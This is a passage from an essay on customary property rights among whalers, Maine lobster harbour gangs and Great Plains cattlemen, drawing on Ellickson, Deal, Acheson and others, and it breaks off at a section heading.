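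Ellickson admires this arrangement because it let whalers and beachcombers who never met cooperate. But it relied partly on law. As early as 1688, the Plymouth colony required whalers to mark their lances and fixed what they owed to people who towed dead whales ashore. In Ghen v. Rich, the finder ignored the custom and the whaler needed a judge to enforce it.

### Clear rules and flexible standards

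Ellickson's theory is that a close-knit group's customs keep down the sum of two losses: transaction costs, such as time spent arguing, and deadweight losses, such as whales that escape because nobody finds them worth chasing. Ideally, each ship's share of a whale would match its share of the work. But nobody could measure how much the first harpoon and the final chase had each contributed, so trying to set exact shares would have led to endless disputes.

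Lawyers call this a choice between rules and standards. A rule depends on a plain fact, such as whether a line holds the whale, or sets a fixed share, such as half. A standard, such as a "reasonable" reward for the finder, requires judging each case.

Suppose a whale with a drogue on it is worth $2,000. Finishing it off usually costs a second crew $500 in effort, but one whale in ten is difficult and costs $1,200. If the two crews always split the whale equally, the second crew gets $1,000 and leaves the difficult whales alone, which wastes $800 each time. A standard could give the second crew a larger share of the difficult whales, but captains could then argue about every whale. The standard is therefore better only if the extra arguing costs less than $80 per whale on average.

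Ellickson also uses the theory to explain which rules whalers didn't adopt.

| Rule that whalers could have used | Ellickson's objection to it |
|---|---|
| Whoever holds the carcass owns it | A ship could wait for others to harpoon a whale, then pull it away with a stronger line |
| The crew that kills the whale owns it | Crews would argue over the cause of death, and would gain nothing by wounding a whale or recovering a lost carcass |
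| The first ship to lower a boat has the sole right to the chase | Crews would launch too early, and a badly placed crew could block a better one |
| The first crew with a reasonable prospect of capture has the sole right while it pursues | Nobody could say clearly when a prospect became reasonable |

The argument against these rules is stronger than the evidence that whalers never used them. Ellickson mentions a historian's claim that whalers in the western Arctic deferred to the first boat in the water when whales were plentiful, but he discounts it because it seems to rest on an old man's memories of a voyage he made at fifteen. Deal cites the Scottish jurist Viscount Stair as evidence against the last row of the table. Stair wrote in 1681 that a Greenland whaler who was alone in pursuit and would probably catch the whale could claim it from a ship that took it first. But Stair was a lawyer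 illustrating a point of Roman law, so he may not have known what whalers did. The iron-holds-the-whale rule also depended partly on a crew's prospects, because it required fresh pursuit, but captains had to judge those prospects only after a harpoon had settled who was first.

### The lawsuits from the Sea of Okhotsk

Ellickson counts only about a dozen reported British and American cases over the ownership of a whale, and says that the judges always accepted a custom once the whalers had proved it existed. All five American cases about whales taken at sea came from the Sea of Okhotsk, off eastern Siberia. In four of them, the whales were caught between 1852 and 1862. The fifth was decided in 1872, but its report doesn't give the year of the catch.

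Ellickson considers two explanations for this sudden burst of lawsuits. The whales there were mostly bowheads, close relatives of the right whale, and Americans used to hunting sperm whales may have had trouble going back to the fast-fish, loose-fish rule. The more straightforward explanation, he says, is that the trade was ending. A captain who expects many more voyages has reason to give up a disputed whale, because he wants others to do the same for him and to speak well of him in port. If he expects only one or two more, he has less to lose by keeping it. American whaling began to decline in the 1850s, and the Civil War then devastated it. Two of the five cases were between ships from the same port, New Bedford.

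Deal recounts the earliest of these cases, Taber v. Jenny, in his dissertation. In July 1852 men from the Hillman killed a bowhead in thick fog, anchored it and planted a flag in it. The next morning their officer, John Leonard, told Avery Parker, the captain of the Zone, that they had seen only one whale and that it had headed out to sea. The captain of the Hillman's partner ship told Parker a similar lie. Parker's crew then came across the whale, cut it loose from its anchor and found two harpoons in it with the Hillman's mark. Parker kept the whale and denied that there had been an anchor.

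A federal court found for the Hillman's owners in 1856, but according to Deal, the other captains thought the Hillman's men had given up their right to the whale by lying about their catch. Their view follows neither the "fast-fish, loose-fish" rule nor the "iron holds the whale" rule.

The idea that the trade was nearing its end doesn't fit this case well. The American fleet had been at its largest only six years earlier, and in 1855 half of all American whaling ships were hunting in the far north, so Parker had little reason to think his reputation no longer mattered. Hunting methods in the Sea of Okhotsk may be a better explanation. Captains sent small boats out among the ice and fog for long periods, and crews often anchored dead whales and left them until they could rejoin their ship. This would have left valuable carcasses out of their owners' sight, with rivals close by. Five cases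 are too few to decide between the explanations.

Deal found that American whalers had taken disputes to court long before Taber v. Jenny. Ellickson had also inferred from the lack of earlier cases that they managed without their courts for more than a century, but publishers only began to print reports of American cases in the late 1780s. Deal traced older disputes through other records. In Doane v. Gage, over a whale struck in 1765 near Newfoundland, John Adams, the future president, represented one of the captains. The case passed through two courts before arbitrators settled it, with evidence from seventy-four witnesses. Deal does agree that Taber v. Jenny was the first American lawsuit of its kind in the nineteenth century, which leaves about fifty years without one.

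### How settled were the customs?

Herman Melville wrote in *Moby-Dick* (1851) that American whalers had one universal law, fast-fish, loose-fish. He then described whales with only a flag in them as fast too, without remarking on the inconsistency. Ellickson noticed it and concluded that the customs were less tidy than Melville thought. Deal thinks that whalers had a few general maxims, which even experienced captains often understood poorly, and that negotiation and a sense of proper conduct did more to settle quarrels than these rules did.

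Deal also rejects the claim that the custom depended on the species of whale. Witnesses in Doane v. Gage described a custom under which a harpoon in the whale was enough to claim it, with no line to the boat. This custom, known as "iron holds the whale", applied in waters where New Englanders hunted mainly right whales. Whalers in the southern oceans used the same technique to take both right whales and sperm whales. Deal thinks the custom travelled with the men, many of them from Nantucket, and suited any whale that people hunted with boats, ropes and harpoons.

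The Galápagos half share shows how easy it is to explain a custom after the fact. In 1801 seven captains there signed an agreement under which a crew that harpooned one whale and then another lost its claim to the first. The captain who killed the whale in Fennings v. Lord Grenville had signed a similar agreement in 1805. Deal thinks the rule was meant to stop one ship from claiming several whales at once, because some of them would escape or rot. There are therefore good economic arguments both for abolishing the half share (Deal's) and for keeping it (Ellickson's division of labour).

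Judges may have made whalers' customs look more uniform than they were, and may even have helped to make them more uniform. In Addison v. Row, men from the Caledonia had gone to help the crew of the Priscilla with a harpooned whale, killed it after it broke free, and kept it. A Scottish court gave the whale to the Priscilla in 1792 because her crew had still been chasing it. The House of Lords reversed the decision, ruling that a loose whale belonged to the next crew to harpoon it and keep it on the line. Deal believes that some Greenland whalers had until then returned such whales to the first crew, and that the practice died out after 1800, once the courts had declared fast-fish, loose-fish to be the custom. His evidence for the older practice is slight, mainly a geography book from the 1770s and the Scottish judge's opinion, which drew more on Roman law than on what whalers did.

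Deal relies on the log that Scoresby kept in 1812 for the claim that captains settled quarrels case by case. Scoresby was then twenty-two and in his second year as captain of the Resolution, and his father was captain of the John. On 21 July, near Spitsbergen, Scoresby sent his boats to help the John's crew, who had a bowhead on a line. The John's harpoon came out, and the Resolution's men harpooned the whale and took it. Scoresby agreed that they had a legal right to it under fast-fish, loose-fish, but thought that "by the laws of honour" it belonged to the John, whose crew had struck it first. His men replied that the John's boats had fallen behind and would never have caught it.

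Scoresby went aboard the John and offered to split the whale. His father seemed to agree, then lost his temper, blamed his son for the dispute and threatened to take it to court in England. Scoresby returned to the Resolution, where his crew stripped the whale, and the dispute never reached a court. Deal is right that neither captain treated the custom as final. But the crew did, and the Resolution kept the whale, as the custom required, against the wishes of both captains. Scoresby was still ambivalent in his book eight years later. He defended the custom, but he also called it robbery to take a whale with another ship's harpoon in it unless that ship had little chance of recovering it.

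### A whale hunt in the laboratory

The historical record cannot show what the same people would have done with different prey. In *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property*, Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues (2012) tested this with a computer game modelled on the hunt, played by 144 students. Each student moved a stick figure around a screen and threw lines at moving circles worth a dollar each. The instructions did not mention whales. If two students caught the same circle at once, each got 25 cents and the other 50 cents was lost, so a group earned most if its members left each other's catches alone.

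Students could buy plain lines for 10 cents or coloured ones for 20. Both worked equally well, but a circle hit by a coloured line took on the thrower's colour and kept it even if it escaped. Paying extra made sense only for students who expected others to respect the mark, as they would under the "iron holds the whale" rule. Between hunts, students could chat and send each other circles or money.

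Twelve groups of six played twenty-six rounds, the first half in pairs and the second half all together. Half of the groups hunted slow circles called "right whales", which a first throw caught three times in four. The others hunted "sperm whales", which moved 50% faster and which a first throw caught only once in four. The researchers predicted that groups hunting right whales would use fast-fish, loose-fish more often, and that groups hunting sperm whales would use iron holds the whale more often.

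The results did not support this. In the last six rounds, all six groups with fast circles made more throws that fitted the "fast-fish, loose-fish" rule than the "iron holds the whale" rule. If anything, coloured lines were more popular in the groups with slow circles. Few students shared their catch. In three of the slow-circle groups, students threw at a circle already on someone else's line an average of 1.8 times a round, and in the other three they did so 8 times. The three groups with fewer of these throws had all agreed in the chat to leave each other's catches alone, or, as one student put it, "first tagged first served".

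The researchers then ran six larger sessions to see whether it mattered who was in a group. After thirteen rounds in pairs, they put the students from the pairs that had raided each other's catches least into a "civil" group and the rest into a "rude" one, without telling them. Over the last six rounds with slow circles, the civil groups averaged 9.3 raids and the rude groups 29.3. Five of the six civil groups followed fast-fish, loose-fish in more than 80 percent of their other throws.

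Then, without warning, the circles became fast for thirteen more rounds. Raids in the civil groups rose on average, but the change was statistically clear in only three of the six. Their use of the "iron holds the whale" rule did not rise. The old rule was weakening, but the students had not found a new one. In one civil group, a student demanded half of an escaped circle bearing their colour, but the student who had caught it refused because the first had lost it.

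Wilson and colleagues conclude that suitable prey is not enough to produce a custom, and that group members must also be inclined to avoid quarrels from the start. They suggest that the whaling trade selected for such people, since captains who kept fighting over whales would have lost money and left. This adds to Ellickson's theory, which starts from a cooperative community. The experiment is a weaker test of his claim about particular customs, because it made the "iron holds the whale" rule unusually expensive. A mark cost the students a tenth of a circle's value, whereas whalers commonly threw harpoons that already bore their ship's mark. The students also had at most 78 minutes with the fast circles, while American whalers had decades to adapt to sperm whales.

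### What survives of Ellickson's claim

The evidence best supports Ellickson's view that property can arise without the state. American whalers increasingly used the "iron holds the whale" rule when every British decision on whale ownership supported other customs, and American lawyers relied heavily on British law reports. Whalers who took their rules from the courts would not have done this. Deal, despite his criticism, also describes a close-knit community that divided a valuable catch with little violence and few lawsuits. The British fleet off Greenland is a less convincing example because the House of Lords may have settled its custom.

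His claim that whalers chose the customs that made them richest holds only loosely. All three customs rewarded the first crew to strike and gave somebody a reason to bring in a whale that would otherwise have gone to waste. Deal agrees that any whaler would have said the first harpoon gave a crew an advantage. This is enough to exclude the worst rules, such as letting a ship pull a whale away from the crew that had harpooned it.

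The theory does much less to explain why a particular fleet had the custom it did. Ellickson admits that customs varied by fishing ground, not by species. He suggests that whalers found it simplest to have one rule for each ground and chose the rule that best suited the most valuable whale there. That may be true, but he also warns that after-the-fact explanations can be too neat. He considered only the whalers' own wealth, not the harm overhunting did to others, and he had no figures on how many whales escaped or how long captains spent arguing under each custom. Without such figures, the theory can explain the half share at the Galápagos and its abolition equally well.

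## How do Maine lobster fishers defend territories the state does not recognise?

The lobster fishers of Maine, in the north-eastern United States, claim the places where lobsters live, whereas whalers claimed a whale only after striking it. The fishers of each harbour treat one stretch of sea floor as their own, though state law gives them no such right. They catch lobsters in baited traps on the bottom, with a line running up to a buoy. They leave the traps unattended for days, so neighbours can easily punish a trespasser by cutting the lines.

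James Acheson, an anthropologist at the University of Maine, did much of the research on these claims. He grew up inland and recalled in *Territories of the Lobstermen* (1972) that he knew only vaguely of the territories until he found evidence of them. For his 1988 book *The Lobster Gangs of Maine*, he lived in a lobstering community for a year and spent days on the docks and at sea, according to the University of Maine's *Lobster Management Subject of New Book by UMaine Anthropologist*.

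### Getting into a harbour gang

Acheson called the people who fish from one harbour a "harbour gang". In *Capturing the Commons*, he explains that a newcomer needs a state licence and then admission to a gang, whose members may set traps only in its territory. People earn admission by working hard and respecting the older captains, but a good deal depends on their family name and home port.

Cardoso (2020), in *The lobster gangs of Maine in a changing fishery*, interviewed fifteen fishers around Mount Desert Island after working a season on a Bar Harbor boat. One captain, from the island harbour of Islesford, had spent seven years on a waiting list for a licence while crewing for somebody else. By then the other fishers had seen the newcomer work through bad weather and poor catches, which the captain thought mattered because a licence "doesn't necessarily mean that everyone's gonna let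 you fish".

A lobsterman told the Gulf of Maine Times that a newcomer to the island of Criehaven must buy out an existing fisher's share and win the others' acceptance. His daughter was fishing 150 traps on a student licence. Even after the 1,000 hours she needed for a full licence, she would have to wait for one of the island's fishers to retire. Some territorial groups are smaller than a harbour's fleet. The magazine VQR described seven men, three of them relatives, who claimed the sea bottom off the south shore of Isle au Haut for themselves.

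Nobody publishes the boundaries. Points of land and buoys mark them, and they vary from harbour to harbour, according to the trade magazine National Fisherman. Fishers can make exceptions for individuals. An older Bar Harbor fisher told Cardoso about a captain from Sorrento, across the bay, whom everyone liked and who was careful about where he set his traps. Bar Harbor's fishers let him fish Cod Ledge, some of their best bottom, and probably let nobody else from the upper bay do so.

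### Island lines and mainland lines

Acheson distinguished two kinds of territory by how strictly a gang kept others out. In "nucleated" territories, typical of mainland harbours, a gang guarded the water near its harbour closely and cared less about the rest, so neighbouring gangs mixed at the edges. In "perimeter-defended" territories, typical of islands, the gang defended the whole area up to the boundary. He found that fishers in perimeter-defended territories caught more lobster per trap, landed larger lobsters and earned more.

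Keeping people out of a territory reduces the number of traps in it. *Lobster Catch-to-Trap Ratio Studied*, in Fishermen's Voice, reports 11,000 traps in 3.6 square nautical miles off Tenants Harbor, on the mainland, or about 3,000 per square mile. The conservation area around Monhegan Island had about 3,600 traps in 28 square miles, or roughly 130 per square mile. Monhegan had by then obtained legal protection for its waters, so custom alone did not produce the lower density.

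Acheson's later work shows why a simple comparison of catches can mislead. For *Factors Influencing Productivity of Metal and Wooden Lobster Traps* (1980), Acheson and his assistants rode on lobster boats and recorded 7,716 trap hauls. He chose four neighbouring harbours so that location would not distort the results, but it did. Fishers from Bremen, who worked the head of the bay in summer, caught far more than those from Friendship and New Harbor, and nobody could explain why.

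Skill also mattered a great deal. Among New Harbor fishers, the best caught 0.334 pounds for each day a wooden trap lay in the water, and those one level below caught 0.255. With one type of metal trap, the figures were 0.513 and 0.303. An island gang could therefore do better than a mainland one because it had richer bottom or better fishers. Causation could also run the other way, since a gang has more reason to defend rich bottom. The larger lobsters are somewhat better evidence for Acheson's explanation, because a lobster that meets fewer traps has longer to grow.

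### From a knot on a buoy to a cut line

Lobster fishers warn a trespasser before they do any damage. Theodore Hoskins, a minister who had long served Maine's islands, described the usual steps in Soundings' *Maine shooting has roots in a generations-old conflict* (2009). The trespasser first finds a note on a buoy or a hitch of line tied around its spindle. If the traps stay, somebody cuts a trap line and ties it together again. Next, somebody hauls the traps and leaves their doors open. Finally, somebody cuts the traps loose, at a loss of about $80 each, so a fisher with 400 traps could lose $32,000.

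These are graduated sanctions, penalties that start mild and become harsher with repeated or worse violations. The early ones do the trespasser almost no harm, which suits a rule that people can break by accident, since nobody gives newcomers a map of the territories. The retied line does no lasting damage but shows the trespasser that somebody found the trap and could have taken it.

Cutting somebody else's traps is a crime, and the penalties can end a career. National Fisherman describes a 2018 case in which a lobsterman from Stockton Springs lost at least 71 traps in upper Penobscot Bay. The state charged two lobstermen from the other side of the bay and their two crewmen with molesting lobster gear, which carries a fine of up to $2,000 and a year in jail. It also suspended the two captains' licences for three years. The law requires restitution of twice the traps' value, which came to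 $7,384, but three years without a licence costs somebody who lives by fishing far more.

The trap cutters therefore work unseen. Their victims and other witnesses seldom help the police because coming forward only brings more retaliation, according to *Surf and Turf* in the student magazine Brown Political Review. A Shasta rancher who telephoned about a stray cow gave his name and could hear an explanation, but a lobster fisher who finds a cut line has to guess who did it, and may guess wrongly. In 2016, three lobstermen sank another man's boat because they thought he had been hauling their traps.

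Nobody knows how often the mild warnings are enough. A trespasser who moves his traps after a warning leaves no record, whereas newspapers report arrests and sunken boats. The public evidence therefore makes the system look more violent than it is, and the fishers' own accounts may make it look more orderly.

### When a gang defends and when it invades

Defending a territory takes time and gear, and Acheson and the economist Roy Gardner asked when a gang would find it worthwhile. In *Strategies, Conflict, and the Emergence of Territoriality* (2004), they model the fishery as a game in which groups choose whether to defend their own ground and whether to invade their neighbours'. They look for Nash equilibria, combinations of choices in which no group could do better by changing only its own, and use them to explain three successive stages in the history of the territories. Acheson and Gardner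 (2005) attribute the changes to better technology, transport costs, ecological change and groups' ability to organise for attack or defence.

An example with invented figures shows how such conditions can move a boundary. Suppose two harbours lie 12 miles apart on a straight coast. Each spot between them yields $60 of lobster a day to a gang that fishes it alone, or $30 each to two gangs that share it. Under sail, reaching a spot costs $10 per mile from the gang's harbour. Keeping intruders off it costs $6 per mile, because the gang has to be there to see who comes.

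Under sail, a gang that shares a spot breaks even three miles from home. Nobody has reason to cross the midpoint, so the line holds without defence. Engines cut the cost of travel to $4 a mile, so sharing now pays up to seven and a half miles from home. The home gang gains $30 by driving intruders off, which covers the cost of defence within five miles of its harbour. Each gang defends that far, and they share the two miles in the middle. If the police then start to catch trap cutters and the risk raises the cost of defence to $10 a mile, defence pays only within three miles.

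| Conditions | Sharing pays a gang up to | Defence pays a gang up to | Width of the shared strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sail | 3 miles from home | 5 miles from home | none |
| Engines | 7.5 miles | 5 miles | 2 miles |
| Engines and stricter policing | 7.5 miles | 3 miles | 3 miles |

Bar Harbor's recent history fits this reasoning well. Its fishers traditionally held the north and west of Frenchman Bay. The fleets at the head of the bay began growing in the late 1990s and now have about 40 boats to Bar Harbor's 23. Although they come from several towns, they fish as a single gang, and they have taken over or now share much of Bar Harbor's old territory.

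Bar Harbor's captains gave Cardoso several reasons for not fighting harder. Many of their rivals were in their twenties, with few expenses beyond fishing. One captain said that a young fisher who lost 100 traps would buy 100 more, whereas Bar Harbor's captains, mostly in their forties with families to support, could not afford the retaliation. Some feared that the Marine Patrol, the state's fisheries police, would catch them and they would lose their licences. In a few places, the bottom was too poor to be worth fighting over.

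The captains also complained of a loss of respect, which the game leaves out. They blamed the student licence, which lets young people start fishing without working for an older captain first. A Lamoine fisher in his twenties told Cardoso that "everyone has a right to fish". Somebody who believes this sees a knot on a buoy as a threat from a rival, not as a reminder of a rule he has broken, and only the expected losses will keep him out. Cardoso's account comes mostly from the side that lost ground, since nine Bar Harbor captains mapped the territory for her and only two from the upper bay. But the young fisher gave a similar explanation, saying that his father had led the expansion because he knew there were lobsters there.

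### Why gangs and not individuals

Lobster fishers began to organise territories as early as the 1910s. In *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* (2018), Timothy Waring and Acheson ask why harbours came to hold them. Cultural group selection is the idea that a custom can spread because groups that follow it do better than other groups, and so outlast them, expand or attract imitators. Their framework predicts that a custom will develop at the level of organisation that matches the problem it solves. Here that level is the harbour, because its fleet can guard a stretch of sea that one fisher cannot guard alone.

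Waring and Acheson conclude from the fishery's history that territories developed through selection on the behaviour of harbour gangs, while some conservation practices spread through selection at other levels, from single fishers to regional zones. They also identify two points at which the main level of selection seems to have shifted. Their reading is plausible, but it is hard to distinguish selection among groups from bargaining and imitation among self-interested fishers using a single case.

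Acheson's *Capturing the Commons* puts more weight on conflict, finding that boundaries changed as a by-product of fights over access to lobsters and that conservation was a secondary concern. People on every side "artfully constructed" traditional boundaries that gave them more of the good fishing ground. This supports the political scientist Jack Knight's view that norms come mainly from struggles over who gets what. The two accounts are compatible, because a gang can prosper by taking ground from its neighbours. But a gang's success doesn't show that the custom benefits the coast as a whole, including the people it shuts out.

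### The shooting on Matinicus

Matinicus is an island twenty miles from the mainland, with about fifty year-round residents and perhaps twenty-five serious lobster fishers. Acheson told Soundings that you have to live there to fish there. The rule dates from at least the 1890s. It can be hard to apply because many islanders also keep a house on the mainland and spend the winter there.

The dispute concerned a successful mainland fisher who had married a woman from the island and owned property there with her. He thought this gave him the right to fish there. Some islanders disagreed, and four years of cut gear and threats followed. On 20 July 2009, on the island's main pier, the fisher's 68-year-old father-in-law shot a 41-year-old islander in the neck with a handgun. The wounded man survived and sued for $4 million. A jury later acquitted the father-in-law. The state ordered the island's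 waters closed to lobstering for two weeks at the height of the season but reopened them after four days, when lobstermen challenged the closure in court.

Both the man who fired and the man he wounded fished from Matinicus, and an earlier lawsuit had named both as members of the group that decided who could fish there. The quarrel arose because the group had no agreed way to decide whether an islander's son-in-law counted as an islander. Having several ties to one another helps Shasta's ranchers settle their differences, but it made this quarrel worse because the father-in-law could not side with his fellow islanders without turning against his daughter's husband.

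The earlier lawsuit also suggests that fishers sometimes skip the mild steps. In 2006, a lifelong resident recovering from heart surgery hired a mainlander to tend 400 of his traps. According to his suit, several boats surrounded the helper and their captains threatened to destroy his gear if he came back. The next month, somebody cut, damaged or took 380 of the resident's traps. He sued 23 islanders and the state's fisheries department, which he accused of colluding with them. The department denied it, and the parties settled in August 2009.

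Matinicus is unusual. Acheson said the island had had more than its share of feuds, and Marine Patrol major John Fetterman had seen nothing so violent in thirty years. But fights over territory have done serious damage elsewhere. Brown Political Review describes a trap war between Deer Isle and Mount Desert Island in which fifteen lobstermen lost about $350,000 in equipment, an average of more than $23,000 each. In 1993, trap cutting and death threats in Portland Harbor led to a ninety-day emergency curfew.

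### Crowding offshore

The inshore custom has not transferred easily to deep water. According to the Island Institute's *Lobster and Ocean Planning* (2016), the fishery has shifted farther offshore and eastward over twenty to thirty years, although nobody has measured the shift precisely. One reason for the shift is that fishers have few alternatives to lobstering, which Alden (2023), in *Lessons for the Future from 50 Years of Maine Fisheries*, calls the state's last major fishery. Fishers who once switched to shrimp or scallops in winter now follow the lobsters out to sea.

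Beyond about twelve nautical miles, landmarks are little help in marking a boundary, and cutting a line does far more harm. Close to shore, a buoy marks one to three traps, but past the twelve-mile line the rules require at least fifteen. At Cardoso's figure of $100 a trap, a single cut there destroys gear worth $1,500 or more and invites retaliation on the same scale. Gangs therefore lose a moderate way to punish a trespasser without starting a war.

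Only about a fifth of Maine's fleet has the federal permit to fish offshore, so a whole harbour rarely fishes there together. The captains Cardoso interviewed shared offshore grounds with people from other harbours, although some were beginning to feel territorial about them. Acheson writes that such claims can develop when fishers find a productive spot, occupy it for a long time, and then start to drive others off. He thinks the inshore territories probably began the same way in the nineteenth century.

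### Putting the lines into law

Two islands persuaded the state to defend their boundaries. Swans Island obtained a special conservation zone in 1984, and Monhegan later did the same. The islanders accepted much stricter rules than applied on the rest of the coast, and in return state wardens enforced those rules and kept out fishers from other harbours.

In 1995, the legislature passed a zone law for the whole coast. *Evolution of the Maine Lobster Co-management Law* (Acheson, Stockwell and Wilson, 2000) describes how it worked. By April 1997, the state had divided the coast into seven zones, each with a council that its licence holders elected. A council could propose limits on traps per fisher, traps per line and fishing hours. Wardens enforced a rule if two-thirds of those voting approved it and the state's commissioner found it reasonable.

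The law ended a long deadlock over trap limits. Seventeen legislatures had considered them between 1956 and 1995 without agreeing on a statewide limit, because 600 traps was a large number in eastern Maine, while some fishers in Casco Bay used more than 1,800. By the summer of 1998, every zone had voted for a limit of 600 or 800. The total number of traps still went up, because fishers below the limit added more.

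Officials drew the zones' borders to match existing territorial lines and expected little trouble, but all seven zones ended up in boundary disputes. Custom had allowed neighbours to mix at the edges, especially in winter, and the legal lines became much stricter. In 1999, the legislature let zones restrict the number of new licences. This would have achieved little if people from the next zone could move in freely, so a further rule stopped fishers from putting more than 49 percent of their traps in another zone. Some had long set most of their winter traps in waters that now belonged to a neighbouring zone, and they objected strongly.

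The zones also did not help Bar Harbor, because its rivals at the head of the bay are in the same zone, Zone B. Cardoso reports that, excluding students, the zone had about 236,000 trap tags in 1997, an average of 365 per licence, and about 325,000 in 2018, an average of 623. These figures imply that the number of full licences fell from roughly 650 to 520. Student licences rose from 52 to 168, so the total barely changed. Much of the crowding that fishers blame on newcomers must therefore come from established fishers setting more traps, and from where they set them.

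State officers still enforce the state's own rules but leave the harbour lines alone. *Maine lobsterman forfeits excess traps after officials hide tracking devices* (Martin, November 2026) reported that officials had hidden trackers on a Surry lobsterman's boat and accused him of fishing 17 traps over the limit of 800 off Mount Desert Island. Cedar News, under the same headline, also reported a charge of overfishing in a neighbouring zone.

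Harbour gangs have no comparable way to find or punish an outsider who does not fish. In August 2026, a Facebook post about stolen lobsters spread quickly among Mount Desert Island's lobstermen (Martin, 2026, *Anger over stolen lobsters underscores Maine's complicated relationship with tourism*). The post suggested that the thieves were "from away", meaning outsiders. If they were visitors, the lobstermen could not punish them by cutting their traps, because they had none.

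## How did cattlemen divide public grassland that none of them owned?

Like lobster fishers, cattlemen on the northern Great Plains of the United States claimed public ground in the 1870s and 1880s. They kept newcomers off it largely by refusing to work with them. They could announce this refusal in the newspaper, whereas lobster fishers cut a rival's traps in secret because cutting them is a crime.

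After the Civil War ended in 1865, ranchers filled the Great Plains with cattle. Outside Texas, much of the land still belonged to the federal government, and anyone could graze cattle on it for free. Wood for fences was scarce, so herds wandered all year and mixed with one another. Dennen (1976), in *Cattlemen's associations and property rights in land in the American West*, defined a "range" as the watershed of a stream. Cattle must drink at least once a day, so a range reached only as far as they could wander in a day, about five to ten miles.

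Cattlemen had little reason to buy the land. McFerrin and Wills (2007) calculate in *High Noon on the Western Range* that federal law let one person claim at most 1,120 acres. A cow on these dry plains needed twenty to forty acres, so that was enough for 28 to 56 cows. The government's price of $1.25 an acre was also more than the land was worth for ranching. *De Facto and De Jure Property Rights* (Alston, Harris and Mueller 2009) cites Dennen's estimate of $1 an acre, while McFerrin and Wills cite another of his estimates, less than ten cents.

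Texas kept control of its public land when it joined the Union, and it sold large tracts to anyone who could pay. One ranch, the XIT, covered parts of ten counties. *Hayek & Cowboys* (Morriss, 2005) describes how Texas ranchers fenced their land, hired armed guards, and owned every unbranded calf inside the fence. Ranchers farther north did not own the range, so they needed another way to divide it.

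### First use and control of water

In place of legal ownership, cattlemen recognised a customary range right, which went to whoever put cattle on a range first. Respecting it was easy while there was spare grass, because a cattleman who found a valley occupied could ride on to the next one. As the plains filled up, ranchers began to publish their claims. Charles S. Johnson gave notice that he claimed a valley off Glendive Creek, from a point four miles east of Allard up to its source, "as a stock range". Others described their "accustomed range" in the local paper, according to Anderson and Hill (1976), in *The Role of Private Property in the History of American Agriculture, 1776-1976*. A notice gave the rancher no legal title, but neighbours could no longer say they didn't know the range was claimed.

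A rancher could strengthen a claim by getting title to a little land with water on it. For example, he might own 160 acres, a square half a mile on each side, with a stream running through the middle. If cattle graze up to five miles from the water on both banks, his half mile of stream serves a strip ten miles long. That strip covers 3,200 acres, twenty times what he owns, and nobody else's cattle can use it without crossing his land to drink. The Tenth Circuit described how cattlemen controlled thousands of acres this way in *Iron Bar Holdings, LLC v. Cape* (2025), a federal appeals case about access to public land. Some ranchers went further and had their cowboys file claims, which the ranchers then took over.

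People paid for range rights. Dennen found a sale in which the rights, without the cattle or any of the seller's own land, fetched about $200,000 at the height of the market in 1884. Another company valued its range rights at $85,000 in its accounts. A buyer would hardly pay such sums unless he expected the neighbours to honour his claim. But these are only a few examples, and the largest sale took place during a boom, when investors were overpaying for anything to do with cattle.

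### What the associations did

Ranchers with rights to the same range still had to work out who owned which cattle and how many each of them could keep there, which they did through associations. This was fairly easy at first, because only a few people shared each range and they were all in the same business.

Owners marked their cattle with a brand, a pattern burned into the hide, and each owner needed a different one. Montana set up a brand register in 1865 and Wyoming in 1869. Twice a year the ranchers gathered all the cattle on the range in a roundup. In spring they counted the winter's losses and branded the new calves, which they could usually assign to an owner because a calf stays close to its mother. In autumn they picked out the fattened animals for market. A joint roundup took less labour than several separate ones and put less strain on the grass and the cattle. It also made theft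 harder, since a rancher gathering cattle alone could take other people's.

Ranchers had to decide who owned mavericks, calves that had lost their mothers before anyone branded them. If a maverick belonged to whoever branded it first, every rancher had a reason to ride out early. Some associations divided mavericks in proportion to herd size or auctioned them among the ranchers who had joined the roundup.

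The associations also made rules about bulls, because a rancher could save money by turning out cows and relying on the neighbours' bulls. The Little Missouri River Stockmen's Association required seven serviceable bulls for every hundred females aged two or more. Other rules covered disease, the hiring of cowboys and the inspection of cattle leaving the range.

### Why exclusion from the roundup was a strong sanction

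In September 1883, stock growers in Montana announced in the *Helena Daily Herald* that their range was already overstocked and that they would not let newcomers use their corrals or join their roundup.

An example with invented figures shows why this could be enough. The cattle are scattered and mixed, so riders have to search the whole range no matter how many animals they are looking for. Suppose the roundup costs $6,000 a year, and each animal earns its owner $2.50 a year before that cost.

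| Who holds the roundup | Cattle gathered | Cost per head | Yearly result for each owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten members with 2,000 head each | 20,000 | $0.30 | $4,400 profit |
| One outsider with 2,000 head | 2,000 | $3.00 | $1,000 loss |
| One outsider with 8,000 head | 8,000 | $0.75 | $14,000 profit |
| Twenty outsiders with 400 head each | 8,000 | $0.75 | $700 profit |

A newcomer with the same herd as a member loses money, even though nobody has touched his cattle or guarded the boundary. The sanction also takes little effort from the members, who only have to refuse to cooperate with him. Because they all meet at the roundup, each can see whether the others are keeping to the refusal.

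The table also suggests who could ignore the sanction. An outsider with 8,000 head can afford a private roundup, and so can small outsiders if enough of them join together. A farmer with a few cows near the house needs no roundup at all. Morriss makes this last point about homesteaders, settlers who could get 160 acres of public land free by living on it and farming it for five years. They didn't need the associations' help, so losing it did them no harm.

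### A hard winter as a test

Anderson and Hill (1975), in *The Evolution of Property Rights*, proposed a general explanation for arrangements like these. People put more effort into defining and protecting property when it becomes more valuable or when doing so becomes easier. This fits the order of events on the plains, where ranchers first rode on to the next valley, then placed notices in newspapers, and later built fences. It explains less about whose claim wins. In their 1976 paper, Anderson and Hill acknowledge that people may spend money merely to transfer rights from others to themselves, in which case the private gain can exceed any gain to society.

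Dennen looked for evidence that the associations did some good. If they limited herd sizes, their cattle should have been fatter and better able to survive a bad winter. In 1886 blizzards began in mid-November, and by January snow had almost filled the ravines. Losses varied from 10 to 90 percent of the cattle across Montana's ranges, and Dennen attributed most of the difference to overstocking and much less to weather.

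This is better evidence than the sale prices, since the same winter hit well-run and badly run ranges. Still, it does not separate the effect of the associations from other causes. Ranges along cattle-drive routes could not be closed, so a remote range might have lost fewer cattle whatever its members did. Ranchers who hoped for high prices or a mild winter also stocked more heavily. The Little Missouri association had its rule about bulls but lost so many cattle that it postponed the spring 1887 general roundup until July.

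### Why the limit on entry failed

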